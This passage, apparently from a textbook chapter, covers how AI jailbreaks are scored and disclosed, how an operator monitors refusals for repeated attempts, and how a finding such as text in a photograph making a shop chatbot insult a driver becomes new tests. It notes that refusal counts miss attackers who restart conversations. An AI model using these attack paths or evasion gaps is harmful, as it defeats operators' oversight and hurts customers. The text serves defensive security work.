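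The same technique would score 5.05 if it affected only one vendor and one model, and 8.4 if it affected all of them. Its CJS score could move in the opposite direction, because capability gain falls when attackers can get the same output from other models. A technique that works on every model on the market is a serious problem for the industry, but it may add little to what an attacker could already do with any one of them. Because the two scales measure different things, a company that quotes a score needs to name the scale.

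### Criticisms from software security

Software companies have rated flaws for nearly two decades with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes Anthropic's draft but warns that CVSS has often misled its users. A basic CVSS score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS and now uses a decision method that considers such circumstances. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

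CJS has a similar gap, because none of its four axes records whether anyone is using the jailbreak. Anthropic does consider use when it decides how to respond, and promises to start work on preliminary fixes immediately if, for example, attackers are using a jailbreak to cripple a power grid. An equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks would need many companies' data on real attacks, and most of that data is in private logs.

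Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak has very different consequences in a customer service chatbot and in an agent that controls a company's servers. This is the most important criticism for the kettle shop. Anyone can write an insult, so there is no capability gain, and the reasoning behind CJS would put case C at zero even if the scale covered insults. Case A wouldn't score any higher, because stealing a refund takes no hacking expertise. The shop cares about both cases, so it should keep the supplier's rating as information about the model and rate each finding separately by the harm in the shop's own abuse cases.

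Another objection is that companies will have trouble convincing anyone that a low rating is fair if they maintain the scale used to rate their own products. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent organisation such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. Its writer discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. The worry about fragmentation is still reasonable, because a security team that uses three companies' models could have to translate between three scales.

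By November the effort had moved to a larger industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Forum has proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. A scale shared by these companies would reduce the risk of fragmentation, but the objection about ownership would remain because the Forum belongs to the companies whose models it would rate.

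### Reporting programmes and disclosure

A company can rate only the jailbreaks it hears about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, compared how outsiders could report one in August. Among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reports. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both ran bounty programmes that required researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement barred researchers from disclosing "even resolved" jailbreaks without the company's consent.

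Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, on the reporting platform HackerOne, is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, though the programme doesn't pay for findings. Weapons jailbreaks are hardly less serious than cyber ones, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the two programmes differ because of the pressure on Anthropic after the export controls.

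Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, found no way to describe a technique and received no acknowledgement. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper had e-mailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A safety address that nobody seems to answer is hard to defend, although this is one researcher's experience, and both writers find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better terms.

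There is a good argument for some secrecy, because anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it until the developer fixes it, and perhaps on other models afterwards. But a permanent secrecy agreement also keeps the finding from other developers and from governments. If the developer also grades the report by a private standard, outsiders can't tell whether it took the finding seriously. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a developer may prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a written record could help someone sue it later.

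Under one proposal, researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but could describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Software researchers have long worked under similar temporary embargoes. Jailbreak prompts probably need to stay confidential even after a fix, because a software patch usually removes a particular flaw, whereas a new classifier may block the reported wording but miss a close variant.

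For jailbreaks that affect several companies, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected developer at once and publish statistics. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, had already called for a similar centre, along with a standard report form and legal protection for researchers acting in good faith. They warned that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects many, or tell nobody. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting flaws. It sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988, but developers don't have to take part.

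The kettle shop needs something much smaller. It can publish an address for reports, state which kinds of testing it permits, and name a member of staff who must reply within two working days. If the weakness is in a rented model, that person must also pass the report to the supplier, so the shop should find out before signing the contract whether the supplier accepts such reports.

### Watching for repeated attempts

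Most people who get a chatbot to misbehave will not report it. Zhang and colleagues argue that operators should treat attacks on language-model applications as routine and monitor for them the way companies already monitor their computers for intruders.

A simple alarm for repeated attempts counts refusals. Suppose the kettle shop's chatbot wrongly refuses 0.5% of ordinary messages, and a typical conversation has six messages. If the refusals are independent, the chance that an innocent customer gets three or more is about

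20 × 0.005³ ≈ 0.0000025

With 2,000 conversations a day, an alarm at three refusals would go off by mistake about once every 200 days if refusals were independent. They aren't, so it will happen more often than that. A customer who quotes a driver's insult in a complaint may be refused, rephrase the complaint, and be refused again for the same reason. The alarm should therefore bring in a member of staff to read the conversation, rather than trigger an automatic ban, which would punish some of the customers who most need help.

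The refusal count also misses people who start a new conversation after each refusal. Staff can group attempts by account, or by similarity of meaning where visitors haven't logged in. The count will also miss an attacker who succeeds on the first try, so someone should read a random sample of unflagged conversations too.

### From a finding back to the requirements

Suppose a visitor sends the kettle shop's chatbot a photograph of a damaged parcel with writing on it, then posts a screenshot of the chatbot insulting a delivery driver. Staff first try to reproduce the reply, using the configuration in the logs. One failed attempt proves little, because even if the technique works one time in ten, staff need 20 tries for about an 88% chance of seeing it work.

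They then compare the finding with the abuse cases. What they have to change depends on which part of the case turned out to be wrong:

| What the finding shows | Change to the abuse case | Change to requirements and tests |
|---|---|---|
| New wording on a known path | None | Add the wording and variants to the test suite |
| A new path to a known harm, such as writing in a photograph | Add the path to case C | Apply the filter to text in images, and test it there |
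| Success by somebody with less skill or time than the team assumed | Correct the actor's description | Reject any argument that relied on the extra effort, and repeat the budgeted test |
| A new harm, such as a false safety recall in the shop's name | Write a new case | Write new requirements for it |

The screenshot belongs in the second row, and perhaps also in the third if the visitor had no technical training. A team that only added the visitor's exact words to a block list would have treated it as a first-row case.

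The regression test should include variants of the photograph that the developers haven't seen, and it should stay in the suite after the fix.

Fixing the weakness may mean changing the filter's threshold, which can increase wrongful refusals. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. So the kettle shop has to run its benign tests again after changing its filter. If a stricter filter stops the insults but raises wrongful refusals of complaints from 3% to 8%, the fix fails because the requirement allows only 5%. The shop could instead stop the chatbot from reading text in photographs, which it may not need to do when judging a dented parcel.

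Sometimes the right response is to change nothing. If the shop's owner had accepted that one determined visitor in ten would get an abusive reply, a single screenshot of such a reply is within that limit. The staff can use their monitoring to estimate how many people tried. If 30 of the last 100 who tried succeeded, the owner's estimate was too low, and the owner has to choose again between free conversation and staff-written replies.
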